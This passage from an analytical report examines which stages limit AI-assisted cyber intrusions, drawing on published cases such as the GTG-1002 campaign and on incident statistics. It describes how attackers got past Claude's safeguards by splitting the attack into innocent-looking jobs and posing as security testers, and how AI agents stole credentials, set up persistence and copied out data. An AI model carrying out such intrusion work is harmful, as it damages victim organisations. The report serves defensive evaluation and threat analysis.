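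Finally, the models of the time may not have been good enough at the later stages of an intrusion for attackers to bother asking for help. Anthropic's data end a month before any model completed The Last Ones, and the banned accounts had used generally available models. Those models could already do some of this work if the attacker prepared enough, as the espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 showed. But a typical attacker had less reason to rely on them than one with access to a model like GPT-6 Astra would have now. The low figure is therefore a poor forecast of future demand for such help.

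Anthropic could narrow down these explanations with data it may already hold. It could publish the stage profile for only the accounts that showed signs of a foothold in a real organisation, broken down by attacker skill and model. If lateral movement were still rare among unskilled attackers with a foothold and a capable model, the case for low demand would be much stronger.

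## Published cases of AI-assisted intrusions

In the best-documented AI-assisted intrusions, AI agents searched for passwords, set up lasting access and copied out data after the attackers had gained a foothold. Few evaluation suites require this work. Most of these attackers seem to have gained speed more than skill. The attacker whose lack of skill is best documented got into hundreds of firewalls with AI's help, but failed repeatedly against well-maintained machines behind them.

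Five reports have enough detail to compare. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, the company's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, covers the firewall attacker. Muncaster's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Israeli security company Sygnia. The other two come from Unit 42, the research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* covers a single breach in September 2026, and Dekel and Fakterman's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026) reviews campaigns in which attackers deployed autonomous agents.

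| Case | Way in | Later stages AI carried out | What people did | Where it slowed or failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Flaws that Claude found and exploited | Discovery, credential access, lateral movement, persistence, data theft | Chose targets, approved key steps | Most targets not confirmed breached; false findings needed checking | Anthropic noticed how the group used Claude |
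| Firewall campaign, early 2026 | Weak passwords | Wrote tools and plans for most stages | Ran the tools, chose when to give up | Patched and hardened machines | The attacker left files on an open server |
| 72-hour cloud attack, July 2026 | An access key, stolen through a web application | Credential access, persistence, data theft, disruption | One person ran the attack | No failure in Muncaster's account | Not explained, but the attacker disrupted services openly |
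| Ten-hour breach, September 2026 | A public programming interface | Discovery, credential access, privilege escalation, persistence, theft of cloud keys | Set goals, made the main decisions, negotiated | A control on code changes blocked one set of backdoors | Not explained, but the attacker demanded a ransom |
| Agent-run campaigns, July–September 2026 | Vulnerable web applications | Discovery, including cloud systems and databases | Gained the foothold, then handed over | One campaign took 12 days | Traces in scripts pointed to AI agents |

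### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It ran many copies of Claude through its own framework, which split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

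Inside a network, Claude collected login details, worked out which systems each one opened, moved between those systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example it also created an account to preserve the group's access. The agents in AgentCyberRange, tested months later, were much worse at this kind of work and failed to search a company wiki they already controlled. One possible reason is that GTG-1002's framework assigned the collection of login details as a separate job, so Claude didn't have to initiate it.

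Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers doubted this. The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no formula for it. Claude's share would be close to 100% if measured by requests, since it made thousands of them while a person sent an occasional approval. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the human share of the time is between about 1% and 14%. People spent 2 to 10 minutes on finding and exploiting a flaw, while Claude spent 1 to 4 hours. Copying a database involved 5 to 20 minutes of human time and 2 to 6 hours of Claude's.

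Neither measure shows how much the operation depended on people. The operators decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation and, after gaining a foothold, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement and which data to take. A beginner might get a decision wrong even if an expert could make it in ten minutes.

Claude also made errors that matter for the later stages. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Trying a false password wastes time, and in a monitored network the failed login may also raise an alert. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes similar errors in a different intrusion. That attacker gained administrator rights in under ten minutes, but a script also tried to reach cloud accounts using made-up account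 numbers.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five out of 30, breaking into every target would have given the group six times as many victims. Perfecting any later stage would have helped less, unless all five intrusions went on to fail. Initial access therefore looks like the limiting stage for this group. The evidence is thin, though, because Anthropic doesn't say at which stage the other attempts ended, and it banned the group's accounts over ten days, perhaps before some attacks had finished.

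Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* interprets the campaign as a case of AI helping a skilled team get more done in the same time. Irregular added that models still struggled in open-ended networks without human direction. That was a fair description in late 2025, but GPT-6 Astra has since completed AISI's hardest cyber range on its own, though no security team was watching.

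### An attacker who got in and then stalled

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls traffic between a company's network and the internet, and its settings can reveal passwords and the layout of the network behind it. The firewalls had weak passwords and login pages that anyone on the internet could reach, and AI helped the attacker find the login pages and try passwords on them in bulk. AWS found no sign that the attacker exploited a software flaw.

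AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to produce as much software as a well-funded development team might. In several organisations, the attacker took over the central account system, stole its complete password database, and then targeted the backup servers. Ransomware gangs often attack backups before encrypting files, so that victims cannot restore them.

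The attacker made little progress against well-maintained machines. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against patched software and closed connections, and describe one victim's key systems as well protected. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

In one case described by AWS, the attacker gave an AI service the full internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach systems that the existing tools could not. Only about one in fifteen accounts in Anthropic's misuse study asked directly for help with lateral movement, as this attacker did. AWS doesn't say whether the plan worked. The attacker used one AI service for most of the programming and planning, and turned to a second when stuck inside a network. Someone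 who saw only the first company's records could therefore have concluded that the attacker needed no help with lateral movement.

For this attacker, the later stages look more limiting than initial access. Suppose the firewalls belonged to 400 organisations and the attacker gained deep control of 5% of them, or 20 (both figures are invented). Raising that rate to 10% would add 20 victims without any new break-ins, whereas adding them at the old rate would take another 400 break-ins. Because footholds took little effort to get and the attacker already had plenty, help inside the network would probably have been more useful than help with breaking in.

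However, some of the help the attacker lacked was with exploitation. According to AWS, the attacker couldn't build custom exploits, fix exploits that failed, or find another route when standard approaches didn't work. Exploitation tests measure something close to the first two abilities, while the third is orchestration. The AI services of early 2026 didn't make up for these weaknesses. OpenAI's newer models built and repaired their own tools on the Zero Energy range, so the same person with unrestricted access to one of them might not have stalled.

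Another attacker may have failed at the last step, collecting the ransom. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote exploit code in 31 seconds and continued the attack. A specialist at Sysdig, the company that uncovered the case, said that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. An analyst at Expel, another security company, said that the AI may have invented the payment address and that the victim's data could not be recovered. If the address was invented, the attack did real damage but could not have earned its operator anything. An evaluator would have to decide whether to score it by harm or by profit.

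### Two fast extortion attacks

The lone attacker described by Sygnia used AI to look for more credentials, create ways to get back in, copy databases, and disrupt services to show the victim what the attacker could do, all at the same time. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* quotes Sygnia on what AI accelerated, including adapting to the victim's particular environment. The firewall attacker had struggled with this kind of adaptation five months earlier. Muncaster reports that the victim had gaps in monitoring, identity controls and preparation for incidents, which made the attacker's work easier.

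The attacker in Unit 42's September case got in through a public programming interface. Agents then mapped the internal network and searched the company's code for stored passwords and keys. Those they found gave access to the system that held the company's most sensitive credentials, and through it the attacker gained full administrator rights. The attacker then stole cloud keys and used the victim's AI services, at the victim's expense, to support the attack. An agent also wrote an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses.

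The breach is the most detailed public example of AI-assisted persistence. Agents set up overlapping ways back in across five kinds of system, so defenders who found one would still have had to find the others. Unit 42 thinks agents make a collection like this easier to maintain and test. The attacker also tried to plant backdoors in the code that configures the company's cloud systems, but a control on changes to that code blocked the attempt.

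GTG-1002 and Sygnia's attacker also used AI to set up lasting access, or persistence. This means persistence appears in three of the five cases in the table, but only one of the thirteen evaluation suites requires it. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams for longer operations, but none of the three accounts shows whether an attacker kept access after defenders tried to remove them.

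### What "weeks to hours" compares

Muncaster reports that the attacker in Sygnia's case did in 72 hours what would otherwise have taken weeks. ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) specifies several weeks for one person. That is an estimate, since nobody repeated the attack without AI, and it may compare working time with calendar time. For example, 72 hours is seven times faster than three calendar weeks. But a person working 40 hours a week does only 120 hours of work in three weeks, so if the agents worked day and night, they were less than twice as fast.

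The ratio of human time to attack time is larger but less certain in Unit 42's case. The attack took under ten hours, which Unit 42 compares with about two weeks for human operators working on the scale of several red teams. That makes the attack about 34 times faster if two weeks means 336 consecutive hours, or about eight times faster if it means 80 working hours. Both ratios may overstate the speedup, because red teams usually have to document their work and avoid causing damage, which slows them down. But if the work would have needed several teams, the attack saved more labour than either ratio suggests.

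According to CXO Insight ME, Unit 42 simulated a ransomware attack in 25 minutes with AI in an earlier test and called this a hundredfold increase in speed. That implies a much shorter baseline of about 42 hours, close to Unit 42's two-day average for real data thefts in 2024. Compared with that average, the ten-hour breach was only about five times faster. This somewhat understates the speedup, because the attacker did far more than steal data and used over 50 ATT&CK techniques. The estimated speedup for the breach is 5, 8 or 34 times, depending on the baseline.

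Agents don't have to be much quicker at each step to save this much time. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reported that one agent in Dekel and Fakterman's review ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity. That is one every 10.5 seconds on average, while the median gap was 23.9 seconds when a human was in control. The two figures may come from different campaigns, and counting only different commands understates the agent's pace, but they suggest that it was at least twice as fast. An agent can also work 168 hours a week instead of 40, which is a factor of 4.2, and an attacker can run four jobs at once, as Sygnia's did. If the three factors multiply,

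2.3 × 4.2 × 4 ≈ 39

which is enough to turn two weeks into less than nine hours with no gain in skill. A human team could get some of the same benefit by dividing up the work and taking shifts, but it would have to pay more people.

One agent-run campaign in the review lasted 12 days and used more than 8,000 commands. At 10.5 seconds each, that is about 23 hours of activity, so the agent was probably idle for most of the campaign. The attacker may have been waiting for something or busy elsewhere.

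Speed can also substitute for skill at defence evasion when defenders are slow to respond. Suppose an intruder triggers an alert in the first hour, and defenders need 24 hours from that alert to cut the intruder off. A ten-hour attack would succeed, while an equally noisy two-week attack would fail. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

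Most of the reports give little information about the attacker's own skill, so it is hard to tell whether AI also supplied skill the attacker lacked. Unit 42 describes the attacker in its case as someone who understood how to use agents effectively, and stresses that the breach required no previously unknown flaw or elite technique. A Sygnia executive told Muncaster that AI could help less sophisticated attackers, but this was a general warning, not a finding about the attacker Sygnia investigated. The firewall campaign is the best evidence that AI added skill, because AWS could compare the attacker's software with the attacker's own attempts to solve problems. In that campaign, AI supplied programming and planning, but not the judgement to change a plan.

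### Agents that start from a foothold

Dekel and Fakterman's review covers more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, against targets that included governments, manufacturers and schools. Faisal reports that every campaign began with a conventional break-in. The attackers used a flaw in a web application to plant a small program that gave them control of the web server, then handed the attack to an AI agent. AISI's The Last Ones has a similar starting point. A suite that tests only exploitation would measure the initial break-in, which didn't need an agent in these campaigns.

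The review doesn't show how common such attacks are, because Dekel and Fakterman looked for campaigns that used agents. Its evidence also has the opposite gap to an AI company's records. Investigators in a victim's network can see what an agent did there but may not be able to tell whether the attacker had also used AI to find the flaw in the web application.

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework for running agents, but attackers can now download one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published with Mandiant on 30 October, advises defenders on intrusions run with ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks, and presents these highly automated attacks as a new paradigm. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) says ARTEX was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both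 criminals and state-backed groups use ARTEX. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used another open-source framework, Cairn.

These frameworks handle some of the orchestration that once required a skilled team, so they could increase uplift for less skilled attackers even if the underlying model stays the same. Evaluators who test a model with only a basic set-up may also underestimate what it can do inside a framework, especially in long attacks.

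### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and discussed them on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). According to Martin, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker. But the agents worked faster, searched more exhaustively, learned from failures immediately, and cost little to run against many targets.

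The NCSC also wrote that the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". This is consistent with the lack of new techniques if the uplift comes from thoroughness. Suppose a company has left a valid password in one of a hundred places, and checking each place takes no special skill. A person with time to check ten of them finds the password 10% of the time, while an agent that checks all hundred finds it every time.

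Some of the NCSC's evidence concerns the start of an intrusion. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reported that the incidents involved automated attempts on organisations' internet-facing systems. Some caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold from which agents or people could continue the intrusion. The NCSC's conclusion that the attacks were faster and cheaper is therefore stronger evidence about initial access than about lateral movement or persistence.

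If the weaknesses were all familiar, tests that reward models for finding unknown flaws measured a skill these attackers didn't need. That is some evidence of a weighting gap, although the gap may not last. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers are now fixing far more flaws than before, and that in early November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI's most significant effect to come from finding and exploiting flaws. Exploitation tests could therefore be a poor guide to the attacks of autumn 2026 but become a better one for 2027.

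In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which is about what frontier models can do. Its title does not contradict the November assessment, which is about what attackers had done, often with cheap open models.

### Which intrusions become public

The NCSC considers the current frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be quieter. But none of the accounts of the five cases in the table reports that an alarm in the victim's network revealed the attack. Anthropic saw GTG-1002 in its own records, and AWS found the firewall attacker's files on an open server. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports that an agent accidentally exposed the attacker's files in a campaign against more than 400 targets.

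Both could be true, because reports rarely cover an agent that sets off an alarm in its first hour and loses its foothold. Published cases leave out many attacks that defenders stopped early. They also leave out attacks that nobody has noticed, such as a spy using AI to stay quietly in a network for a year. They probably include too many careless attackers, who leave their servers open, and too many extortionists, who have to announce themselves. The cases therefore can't provide a success rate for any stage.

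The investigators also have something to sell. Unit 42 ends its account of the ten-hour breach by recommending its own service against AI-driven threats. Google sells Mandiant's services, Sygnia sells incident response, and AWS recommends several of its own products. Anthropic uses GTG-1002 to argue that defenders should adopt AI, which it sells. The cases can still be true, but a ten-hour breach makes better publicity than one in which an agent failed to get beyond the first machine in two days.

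Unit 42's staff have given quite different impressions of the overall threat. At a media briefing covered by CyberScoop, Unit 42 warned that AI agents had shifted the balance from defenders to attackers. But in an interview Unit 42 published some time after February 2026, its threat intelligence director said that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences, and that market demand was feeding a cycle of hype. The threat may have grown between the two statements, but the director's statement is harder to explain by commercial interest.

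Failures are also harder to see than successes. The clearest accounts of failures by agents and attackers come from Anthropic, which could read the group's exchanges with Claude, and from AWS, which had the attacker's notes. Investigators who work mainly from a victim's systems can see the steps that left a trace there, but not the plans an attacker abandoned or the false findings a person discarded. The two extortion attacks may therefore have stalled more often than their published timelines show.

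## Where ordinary intrusions slow down or get caught

Security companies publish yearly statistics on hundreds or thousands of intrusions, with and without AI. These show where attackers struggle better than a handful of AI-assisted cases can. The limiting stage seems to depend on the attacker's goal. Getting in is often the limiting stage for a criminal who needs only one account, spreading through the network for a ransomware group that buys its access, and staying unnoticed for a spy. The statistics are weaker evidence than their sample sizes suggest, because many of these intrusions had already gone far enough for the victim to call for help.

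### Getting in and moving on

Three large collections of incident data cover roughly the same period. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on the company's investigations. Verizon's annual report, which Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises, pools data from police forces, incident response firms and computer emergency teams. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers cases that its Unit 42 team handled. The credential figures below come from SecurityWeek for Mandiant, Security Point Break (2026) for Verizon and Expert Insights' *90% of Breaches Linked to Preventable Gaps, Unit 42 Finds* for Unit 42.

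| Collection | Incidents | Began with an exploited flaw | Began with stolen or guessed credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Investigations in 2025 | 32% | 9% |
| Verizon | Over 22,000 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | 13% |
| Unit 42 | Over 750 cases, October 2024 to September 2025 | 22% | 21% |

The samples are too different to average the rows. Ransomware accounts for 48% of Verizon's breaches but at most about a third of Mandiant's cases. That upper limit is 14 ÷ 44, because attackers announced themselves to the victim in 14% of all Mandiant's incidents and 44% of its ransomware incidents.

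The figures in the credential column also depend on how each report classifies intrusions. A caller who talks a help desk into resetting a password uses both deception and a valid account. Mandiant counts voice phishing separately, at 11%. Verizon's credential figure fell partly because Verizon began counting pretexting (inventing a story to win someone's trust) as a separate category.

Mandiant's shares cover only the investigations that identified how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. That probably leaves out many of the longest intrusions. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies have used, lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of the break-in had often gone by the time anyone investigated.

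Once inside, intruders seem to rely on logins far more than on exploits. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) lists the lateral movement techniques its hunters saw most often between July 2025 and June 2026. All of them use remote-access services that administrators also use, and none is an exploit. Valid accounts were also the most common way in, ahead of exploits against internet-facing systems. Unit 42 found that 99% of some 680,000 cloud users, roles and services had more permissions than they needed, which helps explain why intruders can get so far by logging in.

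This weakens the argument that exploitation tests can stand in for tests of lateral movement, because attackers usually seem to rely more on stolen logins than on exploits. The size of the difference is unclear. Palo Alto Networks writes that identity weaknesses, such as stolen logins and excessive permissions, played a material role in almost 90% of Unit 42's cases and were a determining factor in over half. The lower figure better indicates what limited the attacker, because a weakness can play some role in an intrusion that would have succeeded without it.

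### Four ways to time an intrusion

The reports time different parts of an intrusion, and in different samples.

| Measure | Starts | Ends | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off time | One group gains access | A second group has access | Median 22 seconds (Mandiant) |
| Breakout time | Initial access | Lateral movement to another system | Average 29 minutes (CrowdStrike, criminals only) |
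| Time to exfiltration | Initial compromise | Confirmed data theft | Median two days (Unit 42) |
| Dwell time | Initial compromise | Detection | Median 14 days (Mandiant) |

Subtracting one row from another would not give the length of a stage, because the 29-minute and two-day figures come from different intrusions, and one is an average and the other a median.

Unit 42's intrusions also varied widely around the median. In 2025 the fastest quarter reached data theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. Unit 42 attributes the acceleration to AI. But the median time to theft was about two days in both years, so the change was mostly among the fastest intrusions. A rise in quick thefts from online services would produce the same pattern even if no attacker worked faster. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI.

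Dwell time is even easier to misread, because a short dwell time in a ransomware case reflects the gang's plans as much as its skill at hiding. If a gang encrypts everything on the third day and leaves a ransom note, the dwell time is three days, even if no defender noticed anything. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, victims first learned of the intrusion from the attacker 44% of the time, from their own staff 41% of the time, and from an outsider such as the police or a security company 15% of the time.

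Outsiders gave the first warning in 34% of all Mandiant's cases. Ransomware makes up at most a third of those cases, so outsiders must have given the first warning in 34% to 43% of the others. Many organisations therefore fail to notice intruders themselves, though not always because the intruders are stealthy. In many of Unit 42's cases, the evidence was in the logs all along, but staff had to piece it together from disconnected tools during the attack (Palo Alto Networks, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report*, 2026).

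AI agents left plenty of warnings in the logs of AgentCyberRange's networks. If an organisation doesn't connect such warnings to each other, an agent that triggers many may stay in its network as long as one that triggers few.

### Why criminals move within half an hour

Criminals' average breakout time fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report*. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the fastest breakout of 2025 at 27 seconds. Either spreading through a network has become easy, or criminals hurry because they expect defenders to catch them.

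Hurry can't be the whole explanation, because someone who wants to reach a second machine in half an hour still has to be able to do it. Spreading must therefore be fairly easy for the intruders counted in the average. The excessive permissions that Unit 42 found also support this.

But criminals also have reasons to hurry that spies lack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes criminal groups as optimising for immediate impact and espionage groups for extreme persistence. The best test would compare the two on similar networks. If spies also reached a second machine within half an hour, the ease of moving between machines would better explain the criminals' speed. If spies waited for days on networks that criminals cross in minutes, the criminals' speed would be partly a choice. CrowdStrike's average covers only criminals, so it can't be used for this comparison.

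A third explanation is that only intruders who reach a second machine have a breakout time, so the average leaves out slow intruders who are caught first. Suppose intruders would need two hours on average to move if nobody stopped them, and defenders remove them after 40 minutes on average, with both times varying at random (exponentially distributed). Only a quarter of the intruders would ever move, and those who did would take 30 minutes on average. An average close to CrowdStrike's could therefore occur even if lateral movement is slow and most intruders fail at it.

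Better defence would even make attackers look faster. If the same defenders had needed two hours to react, half the intruders would have moved to another machine, taking an hour on average. Cutting the reaction time to 40 minutes would halve the reported breakout time even if the attackers didn't change. This could explain some of the fall since 2021, particularly as CrowdStrike's customers pay for rapid detection. The example probably exaggerates the effect, because few organisations remove intruders within 40 minutes.

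Readers can't tell these explanations apart unless CrowdStrike publishes the share of footholds from which intruders never spread. A low share would mean that spreading is easy, while a high one would mean that the 29-minute figure describes a fast minority.

### The attempts that incident reports leave out

The missing slow intruders are an example of survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by the cases that got through it. Unit 42's clients had all called for help because an incident was more than their own security team could handle, which would rarely be true of an intrusion that ended on the first laptop. If defenders stop nine in ten intruders at lateral movement, an incident response firm will mostly see the one that got through, and spreading through a network will look easier than it is.

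Two Unit 42 cases illustrate the difference. At an industrial firm, an employee searching for a restaurant landed on a fake website and was tricked into running malicious code. Defenders contained the attempt. At a medical technology company, an administrator found a fake site in a similar way and downloaded a malicious version of an administrative tool. The link reached a domain administrator, who has some of the widest rights on the network, through an internal call. The attacker then stole data and deployed ransomware, which disrupted manufacturing and shipping. Both attackers got in similarly, but the second happened to start near the highest level of access and needed much less help with privilege escalation.

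CrowdStrike's hunters probably see more failed intrusions than Mandiant or Unit 42, because they watch customers' networks continuously and send more than 36,000 notifications a year. The activity they see clusters in discovery, execution and stealth. These aren't necessarily the hardest stages, since nearly every intruder has to look around, run something and avoid attention, while only some need to move to other machines. Counting the stage at which each intrusion ended would be much more useful than counting techniques.

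Authorised attacks avoid the bias because somebody records the failures too. SOC Prime described two CISA red team assessments of organisations that differed in how alert they were. An investigator who saw only the less alert organisation's account would have concluded that spreading through the network was easy. Larger programmes of such attacks could produce success rates by stage, provided they separate techniques that were blocked, techniques that raised an alert and techniques that were only logged, since a log entry doesn't stop an intruder if nobody reads it.

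### What ransomware groups leave to others

What criminals buy and sell is another clue to which kinds of labor are scarce. Verizon found that brokers package and sell stolen credentials, so ransomware groups can buy access and concentrate on lateral movement, privilege escalation and extortion. Among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had the leak within 95 days of the attack. In Mandiant's data, the most common way into ransomware victims' networks was an earlier compromise by someone else, at 30%, up from 15% the year before.

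The median hand-off time reported by Mandiant also fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The supplier often installs the buyer's preferred malware or communication channel during the first infection, and SecurityWeek notes that the process may be automatic. The buyer therefore gets some persistence and command and control along with the foothold. The ransomware group still has to do most of the work of spreading through the network and getting paid.

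Prices would show how scarce footholds are. The most a ransomware group should pay for one is

value of a foothold = chance that it leads to a payment × size of the payment − cost of the later work

The median ransom payment in Unit 42's cases was $500,000. Suppose a group pays $3,000 for each foothold, spends another $10,000 on the later work, and collects the median payment from 5% of footholds (these three figures are invented). Each foothold is worth $15,000 before subtracting the price of access. Free access would save the group $3,000 per foothold, while AI that raised the chance of payment from 5% to 10% would add $25,000. Help after the foothold would be worth about eight times as much as help getting in, as long as the group could buy as many footholds as it could use.

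At $30,000 per foothold, the group wouldn't buy, and help with entry would matter a lot. But prices may be low because footholds are plentiful, because buyers fail with most of them, or because the companies on offer are too small to pay much. Only the first two explanations would be much evidence of how hard the stages are. Advertised prices are also becoming a poorer guide because, according to Mandiant, suppliers are working directly with ransomware groups instead of selling on underground markets.

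### Opportunistic criminals

Entry is usually the limiting stage for a criminal who takes whatever they can access through a stolen account. CrowdStrike describes a group, SNARKY SPIDER, that tricks employees by phone into giving up their single sign-on accounts, which open many online services. In one case it went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes. Groups like this don't need lateral movement or privilege escalation, and they hardly need stealth when the theft is over so quickly. A model that made the phone calls more convincing would help them more than one that could move across a network.

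Intrusions slow down at a later stage when footholds are easy to get and the valuable data is somewhere else. The attacker who got into more than 600 firewalls stalled inside the networks behind them. Even reaching the data doesn't guarantee a profit. Unit 42 investigated an unskilled criminal whose main difficulty came after the intrusion. The criminal had stolen sensitive files but had no plan for extortion, and then read an AI-written threat from a screen while visibly drunk.

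### Organised ransomware groups

A group that buys footholds is limited more by what it can do with them than by getting in. To put real pressure on a company, it needs control of many machines and preferably of the backups too. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now target backup systems, identity services and the software that runs virtual machines, so that victims can't recover. Controlling many machines and attacking these systems both require wide privileges.

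In Unit 42's extortion cases, attackers damaged backups only 26% of the time, and about 41% of victims could restore their systems without paying. Better lateral movement and privilege escalation would probably let attackers reach more backups.

For a ransomware group, stealth matters only until encryption starts. With an average breakout time of half an hour, a group may finish before staff who work office hours have looked at the first alert. Persistence matters even less, except as a backup way in during the attack.

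These collections do give something close to a real success rate for the last stage, extortion. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay. Perfecting a stage multiplies overall success by at most 1/p, so getting every victim to pay would multiply the number of paid ransoms by 3.2 (1 ÷ 0.31). Better hacking could not achieve that, because some victims refuse on principle or because the law forbids payment. But a group that does better work inside the network, by stealing more damaging data and destroying more backups, should get paid more often.

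### State spies

Spies need time inside a network. The median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases was 122 days, compared with 14 for all cases. If the risk of detection were the same every day, a spy would face a daily risk of about 0.57% and have a 13% chance of lasting a year. Halving the daily risk would raise that chance to 35%, nearly tripling the number of year-long intrusions, and few improvements at other stages could do the same.

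These figures probably overstate an intruder's risk of being caught, because they include only intrusions that somebody has found. A spy's intrusion that has gone unnoticed for three years won't appear in the dwell-time data unless it is discovered.

Spies work on both staying unnoticed and keeping their access, which are separate problems. They favour routers, VPN devices and virtualisation servers, where EDR software usually can't run. Kutscher writes that BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups on such devices. Some spies also collect passwords and other sensitive data passing through the device, so they never need to move further into the network, and the difficulty of lateral movement may not limit them.

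Entry could still be the limiting stage when a spy needs a particular, well-defended target. A criminal who can't get into one company can try another, but a spy who wants a certain ministry's files can't switch targets. Mandiant estimates that, on average, attackers exploited new flaws seven days before a patch existed, which suggests that well-resourced groups put a lot of effort into getting in. GTG-1002 got into only a handful of its targets. Nobody publishes how many ministries a spy agency tried and failed to enter, so the evidence that staying in is the limiting stage comes entirely from agencies that had already got in.

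| Attacker | Likely limiting stage | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic criminal | Entry | Cheap footholds with nothing valuable on them |
| Ransomware group | Spread, including privilege escalation, and then getting paid | A shortage of footholds to buy |
| State spy | Staying unnoticed and surviving clean-ups | A single hardened target |

Few evaluation suites require either of the stages that limit the spy.

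### How company thresholds weigh the stages

AI companies set capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards, and most of these thresholds emphasise exploitation. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nearly every company treats finding zero-day exploits as a major marker of capability. Yet preventable gaps, such as missing controls and excessive permissions, contributed to more than 90% of the incidents in Unit 42's data.

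Some thresholds do include the later stages of an intrusion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' published frameworks. Anthropic's threshold mentions extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Meta's describes the complete takeover of a well-protected company, including privilege escalation and lateral movement. But Meta links this scenario to the capability to solve complex CTF challenges at a professional level, which a model could do without having moved through a network.

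Ordinary intrusions give little support to the idea that most attackers are held back by a lack of new exploits. But the companies can reasonably reply that they wrote the thresholds to catch severe future harm, and that a model that finds unknown flaws in bulk could make the past a poor guide. CrowdStrike counted 42% more zero-days exploited before disclosure in 2025 than in 2024.

### Combining the stages in one model

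Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to turn scattered evidence like this into a risk estimate. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events with arrows from causes to effects. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. The network can represent a single cause, such as the quality of the defenders, that affects several stages at once, which a simple product of stage probabilities can't.

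In a small invented example, half of all networks have an attentive security team. An intruder with a foothold must spread and stay unnoticed.

| | No security team | Attentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of spreading | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of staying unnoticed | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Overall success | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Overall success with perfect spreading | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Overall success with perfect stealth | 0.80 | 0.30 |

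Spreading is the limiting stage on networks without an attentive team, and stealth is the limiting stage on networks with one. Across all networks, the intruder succeeds 39% of the time, and perfecting either stage would raise this to 55%. If only 30% of networks had an attentive team, perfecting spreading would add 17 percentage points and perfecting stealth 13. If 70% had one, spreading would add 15 and stealth 19. The ranking of the stages therefore depends on the share of networks with an attentive team, which has nothing to do with AI.

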